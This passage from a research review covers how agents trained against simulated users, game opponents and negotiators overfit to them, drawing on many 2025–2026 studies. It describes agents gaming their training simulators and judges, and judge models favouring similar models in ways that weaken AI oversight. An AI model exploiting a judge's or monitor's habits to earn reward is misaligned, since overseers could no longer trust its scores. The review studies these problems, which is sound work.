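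The second fine-tuned simulator is a fairly easy test for this last assistant, because the two fine-tuned simulators share a base model and a training method, and both sets of human messages come from WildChat. The results with the role-playing simulators are more impressive, because the assistant got the highest score with each of them without having trained with any.

Suh and colleagues also compared the assistants trained with role-play 2 and with the fine-tuned simulator turn by turn. The gap between them stayed about the same throughout a conversation when role-play 2 was the user, but widened with each turn when the fine-tuned simulator was. This fits Wang and colleagues' argument that differences between users accumulate, although these conversations had at most five user turns.

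### What people preferred

The 283 participants in Suh and colleagues' human study worked on a blog post, a piece of creative writing or a personal statement. They saw replies from two anonymous assistants side by side, chose the better one at each turn, and continued from it for at least five turns. At least 90 people compared each pair. In the table, 50% means no preference:

| Comparison | Win rate of the first assistant (%) | 95% interval |
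|---|---|---|
| Trained with role-play 1 against untrained | 50.6 | 46.5–54.9 |
| Trained with fine-tuned against untrained | 58.1 | 54.3–61.8 |
| Trained with fine-tuned against trained with role-play 1 | 57.3 | 53.4–61.1 |

People had no measurable preference for the assistant trained with role-play 1 over the untrained one, even though it scored about 12 points higher with both fine-tuned simulators, which imitate real users. A test with held-out simulators would have ranked the three assistants correctly but suggested an improvement that people didn't notice.

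One possible reason is that the scores in the cross-simulator table came from the same two judge models that had supplied the training reward. An assistant that had learned to write replies these judges score highly would do well with any simulator. WildBench, which uses other judges, supports this suspicion. It has an assistant write the next reply in 1,024 real conversations, and the assistant trained with role-play 1 won only 55.4% of comparisons with the untrained one. A test for overfitting therefore needs a held-out judge as well as a held-out simulator, unless code decides whether the agent succeeded.

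The assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator had a win rate of 68.4% on WildBench, compared with 58.1% with people. The simulator learned from WildChat conversations, and WildBench also draws on WildChat, which may have favoured this assistant. But the two tests also used different tasks, so the size of any such advantage is unclear.

The human study used writing tasks, which the researchers chose to protect privacy and because they need no special skills. The choice of simulator matters a lot for writing. On WildBench, the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator met 12.9 percentage points more of the requirements in creative writing than the one trained with role-play 1, but there was no significant difference in mathematics or coding. The 58% preference on writing tasks may therefore overstate the benefit for other work. However, the study may have hidden part of the difference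 between the assistants, because both had to continue from whichever reply the participant preferred and neither could shape a whole conversation. Participants didn't try the assistants trained with role-play 2 and 3, which had done better on WildBench.

### Nine unfamiliar users

Phan and colleagues tested trained agents with a wider range of simulators from several developers. They used the same reinforcement learning method to train two agents, one with GPT-5.5 playing the user and the other with MIMESIS-9B, their own simulator. The tests covered eight environments, three of them new to the agents, and nine simulators that neither agent had trained with.

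MIMESIS-9B started as a Qwen3.5 model. Phan and colleagues first trained it to continue real conversations from the user's side. They then added data in which people explained why they sent each message and what they thought of the reply. Finally, they rewarded it for showing 13 kinds of behaviour at suitable moments, such as gradually changing the requirements or not cooperating with requests for clarification.

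With all nine simulators, the agent trained with MIMESIS scored higher than the agent trained with GPT-5.5, by 3.4 points on average. The lead ranged from 1.5 points with Claude Opus 5 to 4.6 with Gemini 3.8 Flash. It was 4.3 points with GPT-5.6, which comes from the same developer as GPT-5.5. That lead should have been smaller if training with GPT-5.5 had taught the second agent habits that work especially well with OpenAI's models.

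The same two agents played in all nine comparisons, so the nine matching results are not independent evidence. If one agent's training run happened to go well, that agent would have an advantage with every simulator. Repeating the training several times would show how often this happens.

The comparison doesn't measure simulator hacking either. To see whether the agent trained with GPT-5.5 had overfitted to it, we would need that agent's score with GPT-5.5 and the untrained agent's scores with all the simulators, and the table has neither. The table shows that training with MIMESIS worked better, but not whether training with GPT-5.5 made the agent worse or just helped it less.

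In a third condition, a coach model read MIMESIS's private thoughts and next message after each of the agent's replies, then wrote a note on how the agent could have done better. Training gave more weight to the words that the agent would have given a higher probability had the note been in its input. This added another 1.6 points on average, with gains from 0.2 to 2.6. The agent never receives such notes outside training, and the improvement held with simulators that behave differently, so the notes must have contained some advice that wasn't specific to MIMESIS.

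No one tested these agents with human users. Suh and colleagues' results are a reason for caution, because their assistant trained with role-play 1 also improved with every simulator in the table.

### A gain that held with every simulator

Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026) report in *Unlocking Proactivity in Task-Oriented Dialogue* that, unlike in the LOGIGEN experiment, training with one language model did not lead to trouble with others. They studied sales calls at a food-delivery company, in which the agent tries to persuade a restaurant owner to join a paid promotion, or a courier to sign up for a bonus programme. The user accepts or rejects the offer.

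The simulated user has a background, a manner of speaking, and several hidden concerns, such as money or extra work. The researchers collected 89 possible concerns for restaurant owners and wrote down what would resolve each one. The user's willingness can rise substantially only when the agent addresses a concern, and it falls if the agent promises too much. A friendly tone alone therefore can't win an acceptance, which removes one of the easiest ways to exploit the simulator.

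The training method, SI-AVPO, moves the agent's reply at each step closer to the one it would produce if it were given the hidden concerns. It also uses the final decision and the changes in the user's willingness to work out which of the agent's turns helped.

Zhang and colleagues used a Qwen3.5 model as the simulated user in training and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the main test. Acceptance by restaurant owners rose from 20.2% to 46.3% for an agent with 4 billion parameters, and from 26.2% to 48.5% for one with 8 billion. Both agents also improved with each of six simulators that hadn't been used in training. The average gain in acceptance was 15.5 percentage points for the smaller agent and 13.8 for the larger.

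These six models differed greatly in strictness. DeepSeek-V3.2 accepted almost no offers from the untrained agents, even though it had the same personas and instructions as the others. The trained agents did better even with DeepSeek-V3.2, which is good evidence that they had learned more than how to get one Qwen model to accept their offers.

The result is weaker evidence that the agents had learned to persuade people. The experiment tested them against models they hadn't trained with, but all six simulators used the same list of concerns and the same rules for resolving them. Even the new personas were only new combinations of concerns from that list. An agent that had learned which arguments resolve which concerns would succeed with any model that followed the rules, whether or not real restaurant owners respond that way.

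Zhang and colleagues conclude from the consistent gains that the agents didn't overfit to the training simulator, but the gains could still be smaller than they were with that simulator. In Suh and colleagues' table, every trained assistant beat the untrained one with every simulator, including the assistant that had lost 40% of its advantage. To rule out overfitting, Zhang and colleagues would have to compare the gains on the six simulators with the gain on the Qwen model they trained with.

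The results therefore don't contradict those from LOGIGEN. Zeng and colleagues' low-temperature agent also improved with GPT-4.1 for about the first 600 steps, and a test at that point would have shown a gain that carried over. One study may have found a decline and the other not because of differences in how long the agent trained, how predictable the simulator was, or how much the simulator's rules left to the model's discretion.

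### Comparing the remedies

Raising the temperature is the easiest remedy, since it means changing one number. In the LOGIGEN experiment it was enough to prevent the decline with GPT-4.1. But this result comes from one agent and one pair of simulators, and temperature can't remove a strong tendency. If a model playing a customer gives its booking number without being asked 99% of the time at a temperature of 1, the agent will hardly ever meet a customer who doesn't. Much higher temperatures would produce more variety, but also more nonsense.

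Personas change what the simulated user wants or how it behaves, so they can produce situations that random word choice would not. Zhang and colleagues found 72 topics in 500 conversations with their simulator, compared with 8 in 500 conversations with one that had only surface traits. The share of the three most common topics was 14.4% with their simulator and 56.2% with the other. They didn't train the same agent with both simulators, so it is unknown how this variety affects an agent's performance with new users.

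In Suh and colleagues' experiment, personas helped only a little. The assistant trained with role-play 3 won 51.0% of WildBench comparisons against the one trained with role-play 2, which is no clear difference, but it scored 2.1 points higher with both fine-tuned simulators. Written personas can backfire if the model exaggerates them, as in Zhu and colleagues' study.

Training the agent with several base models playing the user would address the problem most directly, because a trick that works on only one of them would earn less reward. Zeng and colleagues recommend this for future work, along with personas and users who interrupt. None of these experiments trained an agent that way, so the benefit of doing so with simulated users is still a prediction. Using several models would not help against tendencies they all share.

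The mix also needs some care. Many of these studies use GRPO, a method that runs several conversations for the same task and gives each one credit according to

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of R) / standard deviation of R

where Rᵢ is the reward of conversation i. If a simulator is so strict that every conversation fails, all the rewards are equal to their mean and the agent learns nothing from them. DeepSeek-V3.2 would have been that kind of partner for Zhang and colleagues' untrained agents. A strict simulator is therefore more useful later in training, or with rewards for partial progress.

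Training the simulator on human data has the best support, because it is the only remedy here for which researchers tested the resulting assistant with people. Wang and colleagues also report further gains from it. Using a bigger model instead helped less. On WildBench, assistants trained with role-play 3 won 61.3% of comparisons against the untrained assistant when the original 14-billion-parameter model played the user, and 63.3% when a newer 32-billion-parameter model did. Assistants trained with a fine-tuned simulator won 67.9% when the simulator had only 7 billion parameters and 75.0% when it had 32 billion.

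This remedy requires real conversations of the right kind. WildChat contains open-ended chats, and Suh and colleagues say that goal-oriented tasks like those in τ-bench still need to be studied. In those tasks, a simulator also has to remember a list of instructions, which the specialised simulators in earlier comparisons did badly. The recorded users were also reacting to the chatbots of their time. As an agent changes during training, it may say things that no user in the data answered, so Suh and colleagues suggest retraining the simulator periodically or starting its conversations from real ones.

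Whichever remedy they choose, researchers can test the agent with a different simulator at regular intervals during training. In the LOGIGEN experiment, this would have shown the retail score starting to fall after 600 to 700 steps, a decline that was not visible in the training reward. They could then keep the version from before the decline. But because they would have used the scores from tests with GPT-4.1 to select that version, the final score would have to come from a third simulator or from people.

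## Games and bargaining: what changes when the opponent changes

A simulated customer that forgets its booking number can make a good agent fail, but an opponent's mistakes raise the agent's score because the opponent is trying to win. A poor agent can win, for example, when the opponent overlooks a winning move. Predictable play also raises the score, because the agent can learn the one reply that beats it.

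A new opponent can differ from the old one in strength (how often it beats players in general), style (which strategies it tends to use) and model family. Two equally strong players can have quite different styles, and one developer may offer both strong and weak models. Most published comparisons change at least two of these factors at once, which makes it hard to say what caused a difference in results.

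### One student, five training opponents

*TEXTCRAFT* (Artiles, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) introduces a strategy game that language models play through text. Each player gathers resources, raises an army and tries to destroy the other's command centre, with most of the map hidden. The three basic fighters work like rock, paper, scissors: marauders beat soldiers, strikers beat marauders, and soldiers beat strikers.

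The researchers used the game to see what a model learns from different opponents. In each round, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna played four games against scripted bots. A stronger model then read the games and wrote a handbook of up to eight pieces of advice, which went into Luna's prompt for the next round. After three rounds and again after six, Luna played ten games against each of eight language models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The researchers repeated all this with Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 as the student. The table shows wins out of 80:

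| Training opponent | Luna, 3 rounds | Luna, 6 rounds | Haiku, 3 rounds | Haiku, 6 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive bot | 58 | 63 | 20 | 28 |
| All four bots | 50 | 50 | 22 | 20 |
| Rush bot | 63 | 44 | 24 | 8 |
| Economy bot | 32 | 23 | 12 | 24 |
| Random bot | 34 | 19 | 11 | 4 |

The bots' styles explain much of the spread. The Defensive bot builds only soldiers, so the handbook's advice was to build marauders, which made up 81% of Luna's army. The Economy bot builds only marauders, and Luna learned to build strikers against it, which made up 99% of its army. Luna lost its first four games against the Economy bot and won the next twenty, so a test in the matched setting would have shown a perfect record. But it won only 29% of its games against the eight models, which rarely built the marauders that strikers beat.

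The marauder lesson carried over because it suited these opponents. Claude Sonnet 5, for example, opens with soldiers in almost every game. Luna's 63 wins therefore partly reflect how its opponents tended to play, and it might have won fewer games against models that tend to choose marauders. One such model is GPT-6 Astra, which won the paper's 18-model tournament but was not among the eight opponents.

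Astra also shows that a predictable opponent can be strong. It followed a marauder-led plan in 93% of its tournament games and won all of those games. Other models tried to counter with strikers, but this worked only when they carried it out well, as Claude Fable 5.1 did in three of Astra's four losses.

With ten games against one opponent, the standard error of Luna's win rate is about 16 percentage points, so the difference between six and eight wins against a particular model tells us little. Over 80 games the standard error is below 6 points, and the gap between 63 wins and 19 is far too large to be explained by luck in the games.

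Luck in training could also affect the results, because each condition had only one training run. Luna's result with the Rush bot fell from 63 wins to 44 between the third and sixth rounds, although the training opponent stayed the same. Luna had won every training game since the second round, so the teacher saw no failures to correct, and the number of workers it recommended drifted from 8–9 to 20–24. How the handbook is written can thus shift the result by about 20 wins. The 40-win gap between the Defensive and Economy bots is more reliable, particularly since the two handbooks explain it.

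Rotating through all four bots gave Luna 50 wins at both checkpoints. That was fewer than with the best single bot, but nobody could have known beforehand which bot would lead to the most useful lesson. The resulting handbook included the instruction to scout before deciding what to build.

### A recipe that beats outsiders but not its peers

In *ALPHA-KITTEN*, Ananda Kumar (2026) trained small neural networks to play a two-player version of Exploding Kittens, a card game with hidden hands and a lot of luck. In the main stage of training, each agent played 1.25 million games against earlier copies of itself and a set of fixed opponents. Recipe A-plus differed from recipe A in one setting, which made the agent face fixed opponents more often, in almost 60% of its games late in training. The other recipes also changed how the agents started out.

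The twenty best agents then played one another in a playoff and faced four outside opponents: a player that moves at random, a bot with hand-written rules, and the language models Qwen3-30B and Gemma-4-31B, from Alibaba and Google. The table shows the agents' win rates in percent and their average place in the playoff:

| Recipe | Agents | Against the language models | Against the random player | Against the rule-based bot | Average place |
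|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-plus | 3 | 92.7 | 93.9 | 97.3 | 17.7 |
| B-grpo | 9 | 88.4 | 89.6 | 93.2 | 5.4 |
| D | 2 | 87.6 | 90.2 | 94.8 | 10.0 |
| B-ppo | 1 | 87.0 | 85.9 | 91.0 | 18.0 |
| A | 5 | 85.2 | 89.7 | 95.4 | 14.0 |

A-plus ranked first against each of the four outside opponents, but its agents finished 16th, 17th and 20th in the playoff. Ananda Kumar suggests that agents that mostly play copies of themselves learn to beat strong players that reason similarly, while agents that repeatedly play fixed opponents learn to handle unfamiliar play. The paper presents this explanation as untested.

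Opponent strength could equally explain the results, because all the outside opponents were weak. Qwen3-30B won exactly half its games against the random player, and Gemma-4-31B won 66%. A-plus may simply have learned to exploit bad play. A strong opponent from outside the training programme would help decide between the two explanations, but the study did not include one.

Two of the four outside opponents, the random player and the rule-based bot, were also among the fixed opponents in A-plus's training, so only the language models were new to its agents. The language models won 7.3% of their games against A-plus and 14.8% against A. This is the cleanest comparison in the study, because only one setting differs. But it compares just two training runs, since all the A-plus agents in the playoff were saved versions from one run and all the A agents were saved versions from another.

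An agent can do well against both groups. The playoff champion, trained with B-grpo, won all 19 of its playoff matches. It also won 92.2% of its games against the language models, a rate statistically tied with that of the A-plus agents. Across all twenty agents, however, the rank correlation between playoff results and results against the language models was −0.12, so neither test could replace the other.

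Even the playoff order depends on whether agents are ranked by games or by matches won. One agent came second by games but ninth by matches, because it beat some opponents by wide margins and lost narrowly to more of them. Some trios of agents also showed the non-transitive pattern described earlier, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

Both language models rarely used the strongest move in the game, which passes an attack back to the opponent with two extra turns added, although the prompt stated the rule. The trained agents did this in 31.9% of their attacks, Gemma-4-31B in 3.7% and Qwen3-30B in 0.6%. Comparing the two models with each other could not reveal this shared weakness. Either model would therefore seldom exploit an agent that had no defence against the move.

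### How strong a training opponent should be

Training against a different opponent from the one in the test can produce a better result than training against the same one. In *GIFT*, Lyu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a small Qwen2.5 model to play tic-tac-toe, once against Gemini-2.5-Flash and once against Qwen3-14B. They tested both agents in 100 games against Gemini-2.5-Flash. The agent trained against Gemini won 46% of its games, and the one trained against Qwen3-14B won 75%.

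Lyu and colleagues attribute the difference to opponent strength, since Qwen3-14B won 66% of its own games against Gemini. But Qwen3-14B also belongs to the same model family as the student and may play in a different style from Gemini, so family and style may have contributed too. The 29-point gap is too large to be due to chance in the test games, but it could partly be due to chance in training, because there was only one training run per opponent.

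They repeated the comparison with Who's the Spy, in which players describe a secret word and try to identify the one player whose word is different. The agent trained against Gemini did slightly better (38% versus 33%), but the difference is well within noise. The two training opponents were about equally good at this game, with Qwen3-14B winning 52% against Gemini. The similar results fit the strength explanation, though the choice of opponent may simply matter less in this game.

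Much of the improvement at tic-tac-toe did not depend on the opponent. The untrained model won 1% of its games. After training only on matrix games, in which a player picks one action from a table of payoffs, it won 34%. The agent trained against Gemini won only 12 percentage points more, with a standard error of about 7.

The score also depends heavily on Gemini's mistakes. The test counts only wins, and tic-tac-toe always ends in a draw if both sides play correctly, so even a flawless agent would score 0% against a flawless opponent.

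Zhang, Rong and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Language Agent Strategic Reasoning through Self-Play in Adversarial Games*, varied the opponent's strength more cleanly. They trained the older model Qwen2-7B on six games against a program that simulates possible continuations before each move. Raising the number of simulations from 5 to 1,000 strengthens the program without changing its method. Before training, the model won 35.2% of its games against the weakest version and 5.4% against the strongest. The researchers also trained the model against a random player and against itself.

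Self-play gave the best average result against four test opponents, and agents trained against the search program learned less as the program got stronger. The training method rewards moves that led to a win more than half the time, and an agent that loses 95% of its games makes few such moves. This is consistent with the tic-tac-toe result if the best training opponent is strong but still beatable.

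However, an even match isn't enough by itself. The untrained model won 56.6% of its games against the random player, nearly as balanced as self-play, yet it learned less from them than from self-play. A random player and a purposeful one lead the agent into different positions, so the opponent's style of play probably mattered too.

How much the agent seemed to have improved depended on the test opponent. These are average win rates over the six games, in percent:

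| Test opponent | Untrained model | After self-play | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 28.4 | 54.8 | +26.4 |
| GPT-3.5 | 42.1 | 64.8 | +22.7 |
| Random player | 52.4 | 70.2 | +17.7 |
| Search program, 1,000 simulations | 5.8 | 10.6 | +4.8 |

Most of the small gain against the search program came from Kuhn poker, a miniature card game. The agent still lost every game of Connect Four and Nim to the program. A team would report a large gain in strategic ability if it tested only against GPT-4, but almost none if it tested only against the search program.

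Lyu and colleagues cite another self-play study, *SPIRAL* (2025), as evidence that a model can improve its general reasoning by playing games against itself. An agent could gain this benefit without getting better at beating unfamiliar opponents, or the reverse.

### Programs that overfit to familiar bots

Overfitting to opponents also occurs when a language model writes a program to play for it. Li, Ge and colleagues studied this in *Beyond Static Evaluation* (2026), using a capture-the-flag game between two teams of three simulated boats. Over 400 iterations, a language model rewrote the most successful programs, and the new versions played against a set of opponents.

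In two existing methods, ShinkaEvolve and OpenEvolve, the opponents stay the same throughout. The researchers' own method, FAMOU, adds each new champion to them and gives more weight to whichever opponent the champion has the most trouble with. The final test used five bots that all three methods had faced and five that none had. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash writing the programs, the win rates in percent, averaged over three runs, were:

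| Method | Familiar bots | Unfamiliar bots |
|---|---|---|
| FAMOU | 74.3 | 61.7 |
| ShinkaEvolve | 78.0 | 34.2 |
| OpenEvolve | 68.8 | 31.2 |

FAMOU leads ShinkaEvolve by 27.5 points against the unfamiliar bots, a gap larger than noise. Against the familiar bots, ShinkaEvolve has a small lead that is within noise, so a test with only those bots would have made the two methods look equally good.

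This study separates playing style from model family and strength better than most. All ten bots are hand-written, so model family is not a factor. By the paper's rough ratings, the unfamiliar bots are on average no stronger than the familiar ones, so the drop probably comes from their different style of play rather than from greater strength.

The study is weaker evidence that adding champions solved the problem, because FAMOU also retests promising programs with 20 games per opponent instead of three. The retesting matters a lot, since the rank correlation between three-game scores and longer-test results was only 0.11. In single runs with another model, the overall score fell from 0.521 to 0.450 without the new opponents, and to 0.385 without the longer tests. These scores combine familiar and unfamiliar bots, so they don't show which feature helped against the unfamiliar ones. FAMOU also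 used more computation than the other two methods.

### Bargaining with an unfamiliar seller

In a price negotiation, the two sides' interests conflict only partly, because both lose if they miss a deal that would have benefited both. An opponent can therefore make the agent look better than it is by conceding too easily, or worse by refusing reasonable offers.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained a Qwen3-30B model as a buyer against another copy of the same model as the seller. They used products and prices from Amazon listings. The buyer has a secret budget B and the seller a secret cost C. If they agree on a price P, the buyer's reward is

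R = (B − P) / |B − C|

The reward is 1 if the buyer pays only the seller's cost, and 0 if it spends its whole budget or there is no deal. An offer above the budget ends the negotiation with a reward of −1. Code stops the seller from agreeing to a price below its cost, so the buyer can't profit from that mistake.

The researchers tested the buyer on 128 products that it had not seen in training. They also gave the training seller three new personas: one that begs for more money, one that insults the buyer and one that refuses nearly every offer. In a separate test, GPT-5.4 played the seller. The average rewards were:

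| Seller | Trained buyer | Untrained buyer | GPT-5.4 as buyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B, as in training | 0.766 | 0.013 | 0.402 |
| Qwen3-30B, begging | 0.695 | −0.017 | 0.380 |
| Qwen3-30B, insulting | 0.499 | −0.158 | 0.126 |
| Qwen3-30B, unyielding | 0.117 | −0.369 | −0.001 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.408 | −0.274 | 0.182 |

The trained buyer came first with every seller, including the new model and the new personas. Its gain over the untrained buyer also remained large, at 0.68 with GPT-5.4 as the seller compared with 0.75 with the training seller. Part of this gain comes from learning to stay within budget, which helps with any seller. The untrained model exceeded its budget in about 10% of negotiations with the training seller, and the trained one almost never did.

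One of the figures for GPT-5.4 as the seller must be wrong. The paper gives 0.408 as both the trained buyer's average reward over all negotiations and its average share of the possible savings in completed deals. But the buyer reached a deal only 75% of the time, and a failed negotiation earns nothing, so the two averages should differ. If 0.408 is the figure for completed deals, the overall reward would be about 0.31, still higher than any other buyer's.

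The deal rates suggest that the buyer had adapted to its training partner. It had learned to open with very low offers, in one example offering $10 for an item listed at $70 and eventually paying $30. It reached a deal in 92% of cases with the training seller, but its deal rate fell by 17 points when GPT-5.4 was the seller. GPT-5.4's own deal rate as a buyer stayed at about 91–92% with both sellers. Low opening offers thus seem to lose more deals when the seller is less willing to give way.

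The persona tests keep the model the same and change only its instructions, so they separate the effect of style from that of model family. Changing the style alone cut the trained buyer's reward from 0.766 to 0.117, a bigger drop than switching to GPT-5.4 caused. The unyielding seller is an extreme case, though, because no buyer can gain much from a seller that refuses almost everything. Switching the seller to GPT-5.4 changed the family, the style and probably the strength at once.

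*Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) tested five leading models, with every model playing both buyer and seller against every model. Over 15,000 negotiations, the most successful model demanded a price far above its cost when selling and then made measured concessions. It captured the largest share of the available gains and also closed the most deals. A cautious model that conceded quickly did worst on both measures as a buyer.

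These results show which styles correlated with success among these five models, but they don't establish that a tough opening works against every opponent. The 17-point drop in Liu and colleagues' study suggests that a very tough opening can backfire. The bargaining range also matters, since weaker models in the tournament did well only on expensive items, where a wide gap between the two sides' limits left room for mistakes.

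Bergemann and colleagues also trained two Qwen3 models, with 8 and 14 billion parameters. Imitating examples roughly doubled the models' share of the gains but led to fewer deals. Reinforcement learning against one fixed opponent then restored the number of deals but reduced the models' share. Liu and colleagues' buyer also trained against a single opponent but became tougher overall, so the type of opponent alone doesn't determine what an agent learns. Bergemann and colleagues attribute the smaller share to their reward, which didn't distinguish between sensibly walking away and accepting a bad deal. They recommend changing the reward and training against more varied opponents.

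After imitation training, the models' share of the gains varied less between cheap and expensive items, and this effect did carry over to unseen opponents. This suggests that the models had learned to bargain in proportion to an item's value rather than memorised particular prices.

### Why family is the hardest to isolate

None of these experiments was designed to vary only the opponent's model family, which would require opponents from different developers that play equally well and in a similar style. The TextCraft results allow a rough comparison, because some of the eight opponents ranked next to each other in the tournament.

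In this game, an opponent's strength mattered far more than its developer. Claude Sonnet 5 came ninth and Gemini 3.1 Pro tenth. Across all ten of its handbooks, Luna won 54 of 100 games against Sonnet and 62 of 100 against Gemini 3.1 Pro, and this 8-point difference is only slightly larger than its standard error. The differences between Claude models were much larger. With the handbook from six rounds against the Defensive bot, Luna won three of ten games against Claude Opus 5, nine of ten against Sonnet and all ten against Haiku.

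Luna won 44 of 100 games against GPT-5.6 Sol, which finished fifth, but only 24 of 100 against Gemini 3.7 Flash, which finished one place higher. Sol comes from Luna's own family, so Luna may find its own family's play easier to beat. But Haiku, an Anthropic model, also won more often against Sol (6 games) than against Gemini 3.7 Flash (2 games), so Sol may simply be easier to beat with these handbooks.

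The card-game study is similarly ambiguous. Some agents did much better against one of the two language models than against the other. One agent won 88% of its games against Qwen3-30B and 77% against Gemma-4-31B, while another won 83% and 91.5%. Across the twenty agents, the gap between the two win rates had a standard deviation of 4.4 points, compared with about 3.2 expected from chance alone, so the pairing of agent and opponent probably mattered somewhat. But Gemma was also the stronger player, so these results can't show whether model family contributed to the effect.

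## Why opponents are drawn from different model families

Researchers often test agents against models from several developers because models in one family share training data, training methods and probably habits. An agent that trains with one of these models can learn to exploit its habits. A model from another family probably lacks some of them, so success against it is better evidence of general skill than success against another model from the training partner's family. But no experiment has cleanly isolated the effect of an opponent's family.

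Testing an agent with a model from a different family than its training partner can give better evidence of general skill than testing it with one from the same family. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an agent has improved, and we think it equally likely that it gained general skill or that it exploits one habit of its training partner. General skill would help against any competent partner. If another model from the partner's family has a 70% chance of sharing the habit, a gain that persists with that model raises the probability of general skill from 50% to 1/(1 + 0.7) ≈ 59%. If a model from a different family has only a 30% chance of sharing it, the same result raises the probability to 1/(1 + 0.3) ≈ 77%. If both chances were equal, changing the family would add nothing.

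### What siblings have in common

Parikh (2026), in *Forty Questions*, looked for habits in very simple answers. The study asked 94 models 96 questions, such as "Name a smell. Reply with one word only." Models often agree on the answer, but one that says "petrichor" where most say "lavender" is likely to say it again. Parikh counted how often each model gave each answer, then attributed new answers to the model with the highest score

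Σ log [(n + 0.1) / (N + 0.1V)], summed over the new answers

Here n is the number of times the model had given that answer before, N is the number of times it had answered the question, and V is one more than the number of different answers across all the models. Adding 0.1 keeps a single unfamiliar answer from ruling out a model.

Forty answers identified the exact model 92.5% of the time. The table shows the results for different numbers of questions, with one answer to each. The last column, calculated from the other two, gives the share of wrong guesses that at least named a sibling:

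| Questions | Exact model correct (%) | Family correct (%) | Errors within the family (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 28.1 | 39.9 | 16 |
| 10 | 54.5 | 63.6 | 20 |
| 20 | 78.2 | 84.9 | 31 |
| 40 | 92.5 | 96.0 | 47 |
| 96 | 98.4 | 100.0 | 100 |

If wrong guesses were spread at random over the other 93 models, about 7.5% would name a model from the right family, given the sizes of Parikh's 27 families. The actual share is twice that with five questions and six times that with forty, so models in the same family do resemble each other. But most wrong guesses name a model from another family until the number of questions is large, and 96 answers are nearly always enough to tell models in the same family apart.

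These habits mostly persist when a model is given a different role. When Parikh told fourteen of the models that they were "Ava, a friendly assistant", the method still identified 86% of them from 31 questions asked twice, compared with 98% without the instruction. One model with six personas is therefore probably a poor substitute for six models. However, a model's habit of using unusual words doesn't show how it bargains or answers an agent's questions.

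Shared mistakes are more relevant to an oracle. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compares models' answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. On one, with 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choice. On the other, with 349 open models, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice. Some of this agreement is unsurprising, because one wrong option is often more tempting than the others.

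A regression then estimated how much a shared company or base architecture adds to this agreement. On the leaderboard with 349 models, a shared company added 6.6 percentage points and a shared architecture another 7.6. On the smaller leaderboard, a shared company added only 2.2 points. In a third dataset, in which 20 models rated job applicants, the company effect was too small to distinguish from zero.

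On the smaller leaderboard, agreement on errors depended more on the models' accuracy than on whether they came from the same company. The regression predicts 74% agreement on errors for two models from different companies that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average. It predicts 60% for two models from the same company when one is a standard deviation above average and the other a standard deviation below. Two leading models from rival developers may therefore share more weaknesses than a large and a small model from one developer.

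### How a model can profit from a family's habits

The clearest measurements come from judges rather than opponents. A judge that makes the same mistake as the model it grades will mark that mistake as correct. Kim and colleagues found that judges overstated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially those from the same company. An oracle could similarly help an agent by confirming a mistake they share. When Jiang and colleagues replaced the Qwen oracle with GPT-5 in the affordance game, Qwen agents did worse and GPT agents did better, but the pattern was weak.

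Self-preference, a judge's tendency to favour its own answers, also extends to models that resemble the judge. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured resemblance with a score called CAPA:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

CAPA compares how often two models agree with the agreement expected from two independent models with the same accuracies. A score of 0 means that the models agree no more than expected, and 1 means that they agree completely. Unlike simpler measures, CAPA counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and uses the probabilities that the models give to each option.

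Nine language models graded free-text answers from 39 models without an answer key. All nine gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, and the correlation between similarity and marks was between 0.35 and 0.65 even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers as correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although Qwen2.5-7B was less accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions (41% against 51%). The pattern also held between models from different families, so excluding models from the judge's own family doesn't remove the bias.

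A model can also acquire the traits that a judge favours. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.3 each answer 30,000 prompts. They trained copies of two small models on each set of answers, and the three large models then judged the resulting students against one another. Suppose a student wins a share a of its comparisons when its teacher is the judge and b when the other student's teacher is. The leakage score is the average of

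(a − b) / (a + b)

over the two students. Winning 60% with the teacher as judge and 40% with the other judge gives a score of 20%.

With GPT-4o and Gemini as teachers and judges, the score was 23.6% for one small model and 27.9% for the other. With Llama and Gemini, it was 16.4% and 21.9%. But with GPT-4o and Llama it was close to zero, so replacing GPT-4o with Llama as the judge, or the reverse, would have revealed almost no favouritism, even though the two models come from different developers.

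Li and colleagues then varied how closely the judge was related to the model that wrote the training answers:

| Relationship between the judge and the answer-writing model | Leakage score (%) |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6 |
| Writer had trained on the judge's answers, same prompts | 19.3 |
| Writer had trained on the judge's answers, different prompts | 22.3 |
| Same family and series | 8.9 |
| Same family, older series | 2.8 |

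A student thus had an advantage when its teacher and judge came from the same family, but a much smaller one than when the judge itself was the teacher. The low score for the older series may partly reflect weaker judges, since GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 did the judging in place of the newer models.

The judges favoured their students even though, when asked to identify a student's answers, they did about as well as random guessing or worse. A small trained classifier told the three students apart 82% of the time. Style explained part of the advantage. When another model rewrote the answers to remove their style but keep their content, the score for GPT and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%.

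In a game, an agent can exploit its opponent's habitual strategy. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games. One was the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each earn 3 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both defect. If only one defects, that player earns 5 points and the other earns none. In cooperation games like this one, GPT-5 Nano almost always defected, whatever its opponent did. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated in 92.8% of the rounds after its opponent cooperated and in 4.5% of the rounds after its opponent defected.

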